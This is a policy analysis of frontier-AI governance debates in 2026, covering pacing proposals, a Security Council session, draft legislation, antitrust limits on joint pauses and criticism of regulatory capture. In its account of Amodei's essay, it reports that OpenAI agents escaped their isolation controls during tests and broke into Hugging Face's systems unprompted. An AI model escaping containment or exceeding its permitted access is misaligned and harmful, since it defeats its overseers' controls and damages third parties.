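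In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in a personal capacity. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). IFP, a Washington think tank, later put the number of signatories at over 1,300. It summarises their argument as saying that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that governments should therefore build the option to slow it down.

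OpenAI moved closer to their position on 9 September. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would push for mandatory American rules, voluntary industry standards and compatible international standards. The mandatory rules would apply only to the few well-funded laboratories building the most capable models. The international standards would help determine "when and how development should slow or stop". Lehane wanted governments to set shared safety requirements but did not propose an organisation that could order a company to stop.

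Days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Amodei's first reason was that AI progress had accelerated since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was an incident during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face.

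The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take control of computers across the internet. He thought a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later ones. He wrote that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders should confirm they had, not that training should halt.

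Amodei set out three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

| Step | Who would be bound | What they would do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic by its own choice, other developers if governments require it | Give outside evaluators access like an employee's, including to training processes | Competitors may refuse until a law compels them |
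| Democratic coordination | Frontier developers in democratic countries | Agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Coordinate as far as possible | Verifying that each government complies |

The first step is meant to make it possible to check the others. The evaluators, from groups such as the non-profit METR, would verify that a company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. An evaluator who sees only a finished model can test what it does, but one who works inside the company could also notice if the company skipped a safety check or started a training run early.

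Embedded evaluators could verify an agreement among American companies without a treaty. They would be harder to use in the third step, because China and the United States would each have to admit evaluators the other trusts. In his summary of that step, Amodei does not say who would do the checking.

### A standards body and a standards plan

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for the industry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the companies were exploring a self-regulator like the one that oversees American brokers and investment firms. That regulator is a private organisation that can fine or expel its members, and a government agency supervises it. An AI body would have less power unless Congress required developers to join, because a company could leave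 rather than accept a penalty.

Google, whose main AI laboratory is Google DeepMind, has proposed something similar for the United States. Pielemeier and colleagues describe a Federal AI Regulation Organization that the industry would pay for and the government would supervise. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a developer would certify to this organisation that it had met the requirements. Established audit firms would audit each developer once a year, at first mainly to check whether the developer had followed its own stated process. The government would not get a general power to block releases.

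OpenAI presented its international plan on 21 September, two days before Altman was due to address the UN Security Council. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* mainly proposes a mechanism for making national and international standards complement each other, and a common set of measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. According to *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026), the United States would lead, working with other countries through organisations such as CAISI, and the standards would cover recursive self-improvement.

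Common measurements would be useful even without an inspectorate. If one company counts only successful break-ins by its models and another also counts attempts, nobody can tell from their counts which is safer. But governments would still have to decide what level of risk is too high and who could act on it.

*OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) and *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (Curi, 2026) both presented OpenAI's plan as preparation for that week's talks between American and Chinese officials on AI safety. It was unclear whether China would accept standards drafted under US leadership.

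### The Security Council session

France convened the Security Council meeting of 23 September. Altman and Amodei spoke, as did Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, by video link. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

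Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and companies to share information about safety incidents (ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026)). These requests largely repeated OpenAI's plan from two days earlier. Altman also said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

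Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for preventing misuse and loss of control (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). Governments would probably find the first request easiest to accept, since the Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons themselves. Verification is much harder, as the failed attempt to add inspections to that convention showed.

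Security Council decisions can bind every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. The session could therefore lead to a binding rule only if the American government agreed.

### How governments responded

In February the American delegation to a summit in India had already spoken of rejecting global governance in favour of national "sovereignty" over AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). On 22 September, the day before the executives appeared, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" attempts to regulate AI globally. He said the country was well ahead of China and would stay there. At the council meeting his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about controlling AI did not justify pausing it or creating a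 new global structure to constrain it.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, did not endorse the executives' proposals either. He said every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and called on governments to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He also warned against forming a "clique" in the technology sector that would force other countries to take sides. The Chinese government could see both OpenAI's American-led standards and Anthropic's coalition of democracies that way.

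Britain and France were much more receptive. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not ignore the executives "because they are right". He promised to make AI central to the G20's discussions when Britain leads the group in 2027, aiming for a single set of global safety standards. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the task to regulating atomic energy. Neither country could impose such standards on American or Chinese developers by itself, although each can set conditions for selling AI in its own market.

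The United States opposed global regulation but was still willing to deal with China directly. When Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A hotline would let either government warn the other quickly, but not inspect the other's laboratories or limit what they build.

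Trump also sought cooperation from the companies. On 29 September he hosted executives at the White House, including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA and Elon Musk (Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed Amodei's September essay, and Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. This brought the White House close to the first of his three steps, but the accord is voluntary, so it does not oblige developers to admit outside evaluators.

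### Proposals for an American law in November

Amodei's second essay, published in November, turned to what Congress should require. Amodei proposed five principles for legislation on frontier AI:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess the dangers of their models. State laws such as California's already require some reporting on catastrophic risks.
- **Testing and auditing.** Others would check the models and the developers' claims about them.
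- **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic had promised voluntarily would become a legal duty for its competitors too.
- **Speed limits.** The law would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- **Pacing.** The law would also govern how fast the most capable models improve.

The fourth and fifth principles would restrain developers most. A company can meet the first three and still build as fast as it likes if it documents the risks and allows outside scrutiny. A limit on the speed of development would apply even to a company that did both, so Congress or a regulator would need a way to measure that speed. OpenAI assigned this same unsolved problem to CAISI in June.

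All five principles concern American law, which does not bind a laboratory in China. Amodei still wanted the United States to seek an agreement with China, but without relaxing its controls on chip exports. In the meantime, a strict national law could put American developers in the same position as American exporters after 1977, when no other country's exporters had to obey a ban on foreign bribery.

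Lifland and colleagues argue that a national law would also slow Chinese developers somewhat, because if American models improved more slowly, there would be less to copy. Chinese developers train their own models partly on the answers that American models give, and they could also steal models or research.

Suppose American developers are ahead by eight months of progress at the current pace, and a law halves their speed. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, they close half a month of the gap every month and catch up in 16 months. If having less American work to copy slows them by a quarter, they catch up in 32 months. If an international agreement halves both countries' speed, the gap does not close. The effect of a national law therefore depends heavily on how much Chinese progress relies on American work.

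### OpenAI's proposal for successive limits

OpenAI said in its second blueprint that concrete proposals for pacing would follow. On 30 November it published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of thresholds, and the limits could rise as safety improved and people became more capable (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026)).

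The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to help judge when a model has reached a threshold. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had to choose among 10 equally likely options, so lower is better. Calculating perplexity takes little computation, but developers would all have to use the same text and method for the results to be comparable. It also measures general ability rather than danger, and two models with the same score could behave very differently.

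This proposal goes beyond the June blueprint, which would let a developer release a model regardless of what CAISI found. Under this proposal, a developer that could not show adequate safeguards would have to delay the release. But OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or what a developer must do to pass, and those details will determine whether the first limit delays anyone.

### Where the other developers stand

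The comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues, combined with the later proposals, shows how far the companies differ:

| Developer | Oversight in the United States | International oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An agency that can block dangerous models | A standards body that could slow releases, and possibly a treaty with China |
| OpenAI | Mandatory evaluation with no power to block, later shared limits on capability | American-led standards and incident reporting |
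| Google | An industry-funded body to which developers certify their models | Main proposal covers only the United States |
| Meta | Early government access to models, but no review before release | Does not address it |

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, comes closest to open opposition. He rejects government review of models before release, and argues that even a month's delay could cost the United States its lead. He would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff while training continues. Officials would learn about a model's abilities earlier than under OpenAI's June plan, but would have no formal point at which to object. Zuckerberg does not address international cooperation.

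Microsoft took nearly the opposite view in 2023, when it proposed that a new regulator should license both the most capable models and the data centres that train them, and that developers should give notice of large training runs. Licensing is a stronger control than the evaluations OpenAI proposed in June 2026, because a company may not proceed without a licence.

Hugging Face mostly distributes other developers' models and does not train frontier models. Delangue's appearance at the Security Council showed that the company was willing to discuss international rules, but the specific requests reported from the session came from Altman and Amodei. Open models also complicate any of these schemes, because a regulator cannot withdraw a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

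xAI, Musk's AI company, is not among the five developers that Pielemeier and colleagues selected as the most vocal, and neither is any Chinese company. Musk's presence at the White House lunch does not show that he supports international oversight. Similarly, Fu's speech gave the position of China's government, and the country's leading developers, such as DeepSeek, may not share it in full. They would nevertheless have to be bound by any agreement that slowed AI development worldwide, and so far the detailed proposals for one have come from their American competitors.

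## How the developers' conduct compares with the signals

A developer gives up little by calling for global oversight of AI while the American government refuses to consider it. The companies' conduct at home, including the written proposals they send to Congress, the access they give outsiders and the models they withhold, is better evidence of what they want. The table applies the seven signals from the historical cases to OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the evidence concerns American law, because neither company has drafted an international agreement that governments could sign.

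| Signal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supports the rule before its own government threatens one | Favourable | Favourable |
| 2. The rule costs it as much as its rivals | Mixed | Mixed |
| 3. Backs an enforceable text before a body that can adopt it | Unfavourable | Mixed |
| 4. Takes the same position everywhere | Mixed | Unfavourable |
| 5. Accepts costs before the rule binds it | Favourable | Favourable |
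| 6. The rule contains no favours for it | Unfavourable | Mixed |
| 7. Keeps its support when the rule gets stricter | Unknown | Unknown |

There is too little evidence to judge the other developers against the signals. Senior executives were among the employees who signed the July letter on pacing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But they signed as individuals, and Meta's chief executive still opposes government review before release.

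### 1. Timing

OpenAI's leaders proposed an international inspectorate in May 2023, and Anthropic's Amodei argued for regulation before a Senate committee that July. Congress was not close to passing a law on frontier AI at the time, and the White House has since turned against regulation. President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX", according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Fear of strict federal rules therefore does not explain why either company first asked for regulation.

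The same report suggests that warnings grew louder in 2026 because of the midterm elections and the companies' plans to sell shares to the public. Anthropic published a June post on slowing AI development days after it filed confidentially to go public (Bloomberg, *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*, 2026). It announced a training delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Critics call this "doom marketing", or advertising a product by calling it dangerous.

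A share offering in 2026 can't explain advocacy that began three years earlier, though it may explain some of the publicity. A reputation for caution is also worth money. Amodei writes that many recruits, and sometimes customers, chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices.

### 2. Who would bear the costs

The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI propose would mostly exempt small developers. Anthropic's framework covers only companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder. OpenAI would apply its mandatory rules to a few well-funded laboratories. These rules are much less likely to drive out small firms than the testing costs that threatened small cigarette makers.

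Startups nevertheless dispute that revenue thresholds spare them, according to an article in Lawfare. Compliance also takes the largest share of revenue from a company that has just crossed the threshold. If it cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue from a company earning $500 million and 0.04% from one earning $50 billion. That is a real disadvantage for the smaller company, but probably not enough to stop a challenger that can already afford to train frontier models.

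Different kinds of limit affect the largest companies differently. A cap on the speed of progress slows every company and so preserves the leader's lead, while a capability threshold stops the leader first and lets competitors catch up. Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to a cap on the computing power used for research, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. OpenAI's proposed limits also depend on capability. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore back the type of limit that could disadvantage a leading developer more. But a company with better safeguards than its competitors could clear each threshold sooner, and Anthropic may expect to be that company.

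Requiring every developer to admit outside evaluators would add little to Anthropic's costs, because Anthropic has already admitted them. Such a requirement would resemble exporting a standard, except that Anthropic adopted the standard voluntarily.

Publishers of open-weight models could lose more under regulation, because a regulator can't recall a model that anyone can download and so would have reason to demand more proof of safety before release. Open models also compete with paid ones. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, a hostile essay, notes that Amodei has repeatedly warned against releasing the weights of powerful models. The technical concern is sound and also fits Anthropic's commercial interest, much like DuPont's objection to climate credits for newer foreign factories.

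Alongside domestic rules, Amodei wants measures that would deliberately place heavy burdens on Chinese developers: export controls on chips, a ban on remote access from China to data centres, and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers (Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He argues that these measures would let democracies build AI carefully without losing their lead. They would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals even if Congress never slowed an American company. A useful test would be whether Anthropic kept pressing for limits on itself if export controls tightened first.

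### 3. Enforceable texts and the leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). These thresholds mirror California's AI laws, but the word "imminent" makes them hard to use, because a model that could help a novice make a pathogen might be dangerous for months before any particular attack was close.

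The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court. In Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the main complaints are about how the draft would constrain that court and the department:

- The court would owe no deference to the department or to the independent evaluator.
- It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do, but the draft does not mention the harm of failing to block it.
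- Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July, does set standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI expects that without such standards, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest, least bothersome checks. Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with improvements on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

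Hashim attributes the draft's weakness to business interests and to Anthropic's fear of the executive branch, which had singled the company out. A company in that position has reason to want a judge to check a hostile official's power. But the same protection would cover every other developer, including careless ones.

Anthropic proposed a specific text to a legislature that could enact it, which the oil companies of 2015 never did. The text was much weaker than the regulator Anthropic had described in public. In November, Amodei went further than both the text and that description, writing that government should be able to block internal training as well as commercial releases. His proposals are still principles, and to turn them into a bill, Anthropic would have to specify how easily an official could use the power.

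OpenAI gave Congress a fairly detailed plan in June, but the plan included no power to stop a release. Its November proposal for limits on capability sounds stricter, but Parekh points out that it names no government role, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. A developer that ignored the limits would therefore face no penalty.

### 4. Consistency

*Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Congress in June not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law. The draft that leaked four months later would have overridden state laws on frontier AI in exchange for federal rules that safety advocates considered too weak. This is the most damaging evidence against Anthropic, because outsiders seldom see what a company asks for in private.

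Anthropic has given two explanations. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft translated ideas from the company's published framework for a few congressional offices. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). On 7 December, Amodei said that he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

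Both may be true. If Amodei had not read the draft, it is weaker evidence of his own intentions. But the people who deal with Congress will also negotiate the final wording, so their draft may predict the company's conduct better than Amodei's essays do.

Anthropic's record on outside testing has a similar gap. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Days later, Amodei promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee. The refusal and the promise are compatible if Anthropic objected to something specific to the British test, but a company that wants common international testing has good reason to cooperate with existing institutes.

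OpenAI's difficulty is political money. In June it said that it had given nothing to candidates or to super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections, and that it had no employee-funded political committee (OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026)). But its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have supported Leading the Future, a super PAC that has opposed a patchwork of state AI laws. OpenAI says they acted in a personal capacity and that it does not direct the group or have visibility into its operations.

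This is less direct than Shell's payments to the association that fought Washington's carbon fee, because the money did not come from the company. Still, Brockman, OpenAI's president, also signed the company's November call for shared limits on AI. A legislator deciding whether to support such limits may care less about whether the company paid for an election campaign than about which side its president supported.

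### 5. Costs already accepted

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. It also delayed the main training run of its next model from November to January, and said it would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a full six-week setback would erase nearly half its lead.

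The effect on the danger is much smaller. Lifland (2026) uses a forecasting model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues while the training run waits. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the postponement. The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept to it while AI took over more of the research, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

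How much the delay reveals about Anthropic's motives, though, depends on how much the company loses by waiting, not on how much safer the delay makes anyone. That loss is uncertain, and the safety benefit is small, because Anthropic can use the six weeks to improve its methods and may start the run with a better design. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company would have been ready in November, but the embedded evaluators could report this if Anthropic lets them publish their findings.

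Other conduct points the opposite way. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, the company loosened an earlier pledge to delay risky models and would no longer hold back if rivals caught up. Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment and could drop it just as easily. It also went ahead with its share offering.

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September. Reuters reported the same month that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Holding back a model means giving up legal sales, as DuPont and Occidental did. But the pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and any company might want to repair its controls after that, if only to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI's steps look at least as expensive as Anthropic's but are harder for outsiders to check.

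### 6. Favours

OpenAI's June plan contains two provisions that favour developers. It would override state laws on the risks it covers, and it would let a developer release a model without penalty if the federal evaluator missed its deadline. An understaffed evaluator would miss many deadlines, so developers would benefit most from the second provision when oversight was weakest.

Like the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's draft went further and would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks this would probably have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

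After the leak, Cimino said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Amodei's November essay then took nearly the opposite position, calling for a federal law that would mainly set a floor, let states go further in most areas, and not weaken companies' liability for harm (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Keeping that liability would deny developers the kind of legal defence that cigarette makers got in 1965. If the rewritten bill matches the essay, most of this objection will no longer apply.

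### 7. Stricter rules

No government has yet tightened a rule that either company championed, so this signal is unknown for both. Their proposals became stricter during 2026, but so did public opinion, and Philip Morris also asked for regulation when its reputation needed repair.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive AI legislation, though President Trump could veto it. That legislation may soon test the companies, which will have to say whether they support licensed evaluators and a practical power to block models when a bill containing both might pass. If a veto is likely, they would risk little by supporting these measures, just as ExxonMobil risked little by supporting a carbon tax.

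### The proposed antitrust exemption

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a competitor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI's leaders that a slowdown may be necessary but that no laboratory can risk slowing down by itself. In June Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI has talked to companies including Anthropic and Google about pausing.

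An agreement between frontier AI labs to pause might be illegal. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause is formally a promise by competitors to stop making products. Safety may not be a defence, because the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

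The legal risk rises with the strength of the commitment. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute, but there is little reason to expect the others to follow. A contract with notification, verification and penalties would be more likely to hold, but it would also give a court clear evidence of collusion. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall somewhere between the two in both strength and legal risk. A company that lost in court could owe three times the damage, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

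Some advocates want Congress to protect cooperation on safety. An article in Lawfare suggests using the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks as a model. The case for protection is strong where companies exchange test methods and incident reports, because sharing these doesn't limit what anyone may sell.

The case is weaker for agreements to slow down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". To see why one might suspect this, suppose three developers each spend $20 billion a year on new models, mainly because the others do. If they all agree to halve that spending, each saves $10 billion a year without losing customers to the other two. The agreement may make AI safer, but the companies would want it even if it did not. They would also have a reason to want the law to bind everyone,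 because a fourth developer that stayed out could undermine the agreement.

Felstead favours a narrow mechanism with strict conditions and opposes a general antitrust exemption, because companies could use one to hide ordinary collusion. Congress could also avoid the antitrust problem by ordering developers to stop at defined thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A company that cares about safety should be at least as content with such an order as with permission to make private deals. In his November principles, Amodei asks for something close to an order. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits would fit either an order or private deals.

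### The capture criticism and the replies

Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir and invests in Anthropic, objects that people close to OpenAI and Anthropic fund outside groups campaigning for stricter rules. He warns of "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy" (Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026)). His objection carries some weight because he should profit from a rule that entrenched Anthropic, although his investment firm also backs other technology companies.

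The companies can reply that their thresholds spare small firms and that the rules would bind the largest developers most. This answers the charge that regulation would crush startups, but not the charge about influence, because a company can obey a strict rule and still have too large a part in writing it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about capture, and 15 of them named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss.

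In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. Karpf's best argument is that bank supervisors have influence because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines, whereas evaluators invited by Anthropic have neither advantage. Evaluators paid far less than the engineers beside them may also hope for a job at the company, but if the industry paid them as much as the engineers, they would depend on the industry. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed.

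Amodei has since written that "no one should trust self-regulation" by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one company's defection could put the public at risk. He wants a law that requires every developer to admit evaluators. This answers Karpf's claim that Amodei would leave the industry to regulate itself, but leaves open who would pay the evaluators and what they could do after finding a violation. Until a law settles those questions, Karpf is right that Anthropic could limit its evaluators' access whenever it liked.

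Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers, such as military systems that already use AI to kill people. Yew and Judge (2025) make a related argument in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, that companies use their safety techniques to fend off legal oversight. Anthropic told the Associated Press in reply that it had been calling for regulation for several years. That is a fair answer to the suspicion that it began warning of the danger only shortly before selling shares. It does not refute Shoker's point, because a company can sincerely fear one danger and still find it more comfortable to discuss than another.

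The companies' best defence is that some dangers are beyond the control of any one of them. If a competitor's agents escape and damage computers across the internet, Anthropic's precautions will not help much. American employers had a similar reason to want workers' compensation laws in 1910. The argument justifies having a rule that binds everyone, but not any particular rule, and the leaked bill shows how much can depend on the wording.

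Other critics think the companies want too much regulation. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the notoriously slow American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Whether frontier AI would also thrive depends on how quickly the agency could test a model, and that depends on its staff and budget as much as its powers.

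### How AI differs from the historical cases

People dispute the danger of AI far more than they disputed ozone loss once scientists had measured it. The worst outcomes that AI developers describe have not happened, and people who fear those outcomes disagree about how to prevent them. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China, because America's lead is too short for it to slow down that long alone. By Lifland's standard, even a developer that kept every promise it made in 2026 would be doing too little.

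Compliance is also harder to verify. Chemical weapons inspectors know which substances to look for, but AI developers have not agreed on what to verify. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" means or how to implement it. A developer can therefore support pacing in general and object to every mechanism for it, as oil companies could with carbon pricing.

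Finally, DuPont could accept the end of CFCs because it expected to sell a safer substitute. Frontier developers have no comparable substitute ready for frontier models, which puts them closer to Philip Morris. But limits on new models would leave the existing ones on sale. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic's business customers were still paying premium prices in July. If every company had to wait longer before releasing something better, today's best models would stay competitive for longer, and their developers would spend less to defend their position. A slowdown could therefore be profitable for the leading developers even without a substitute, if it bound their competitors too.
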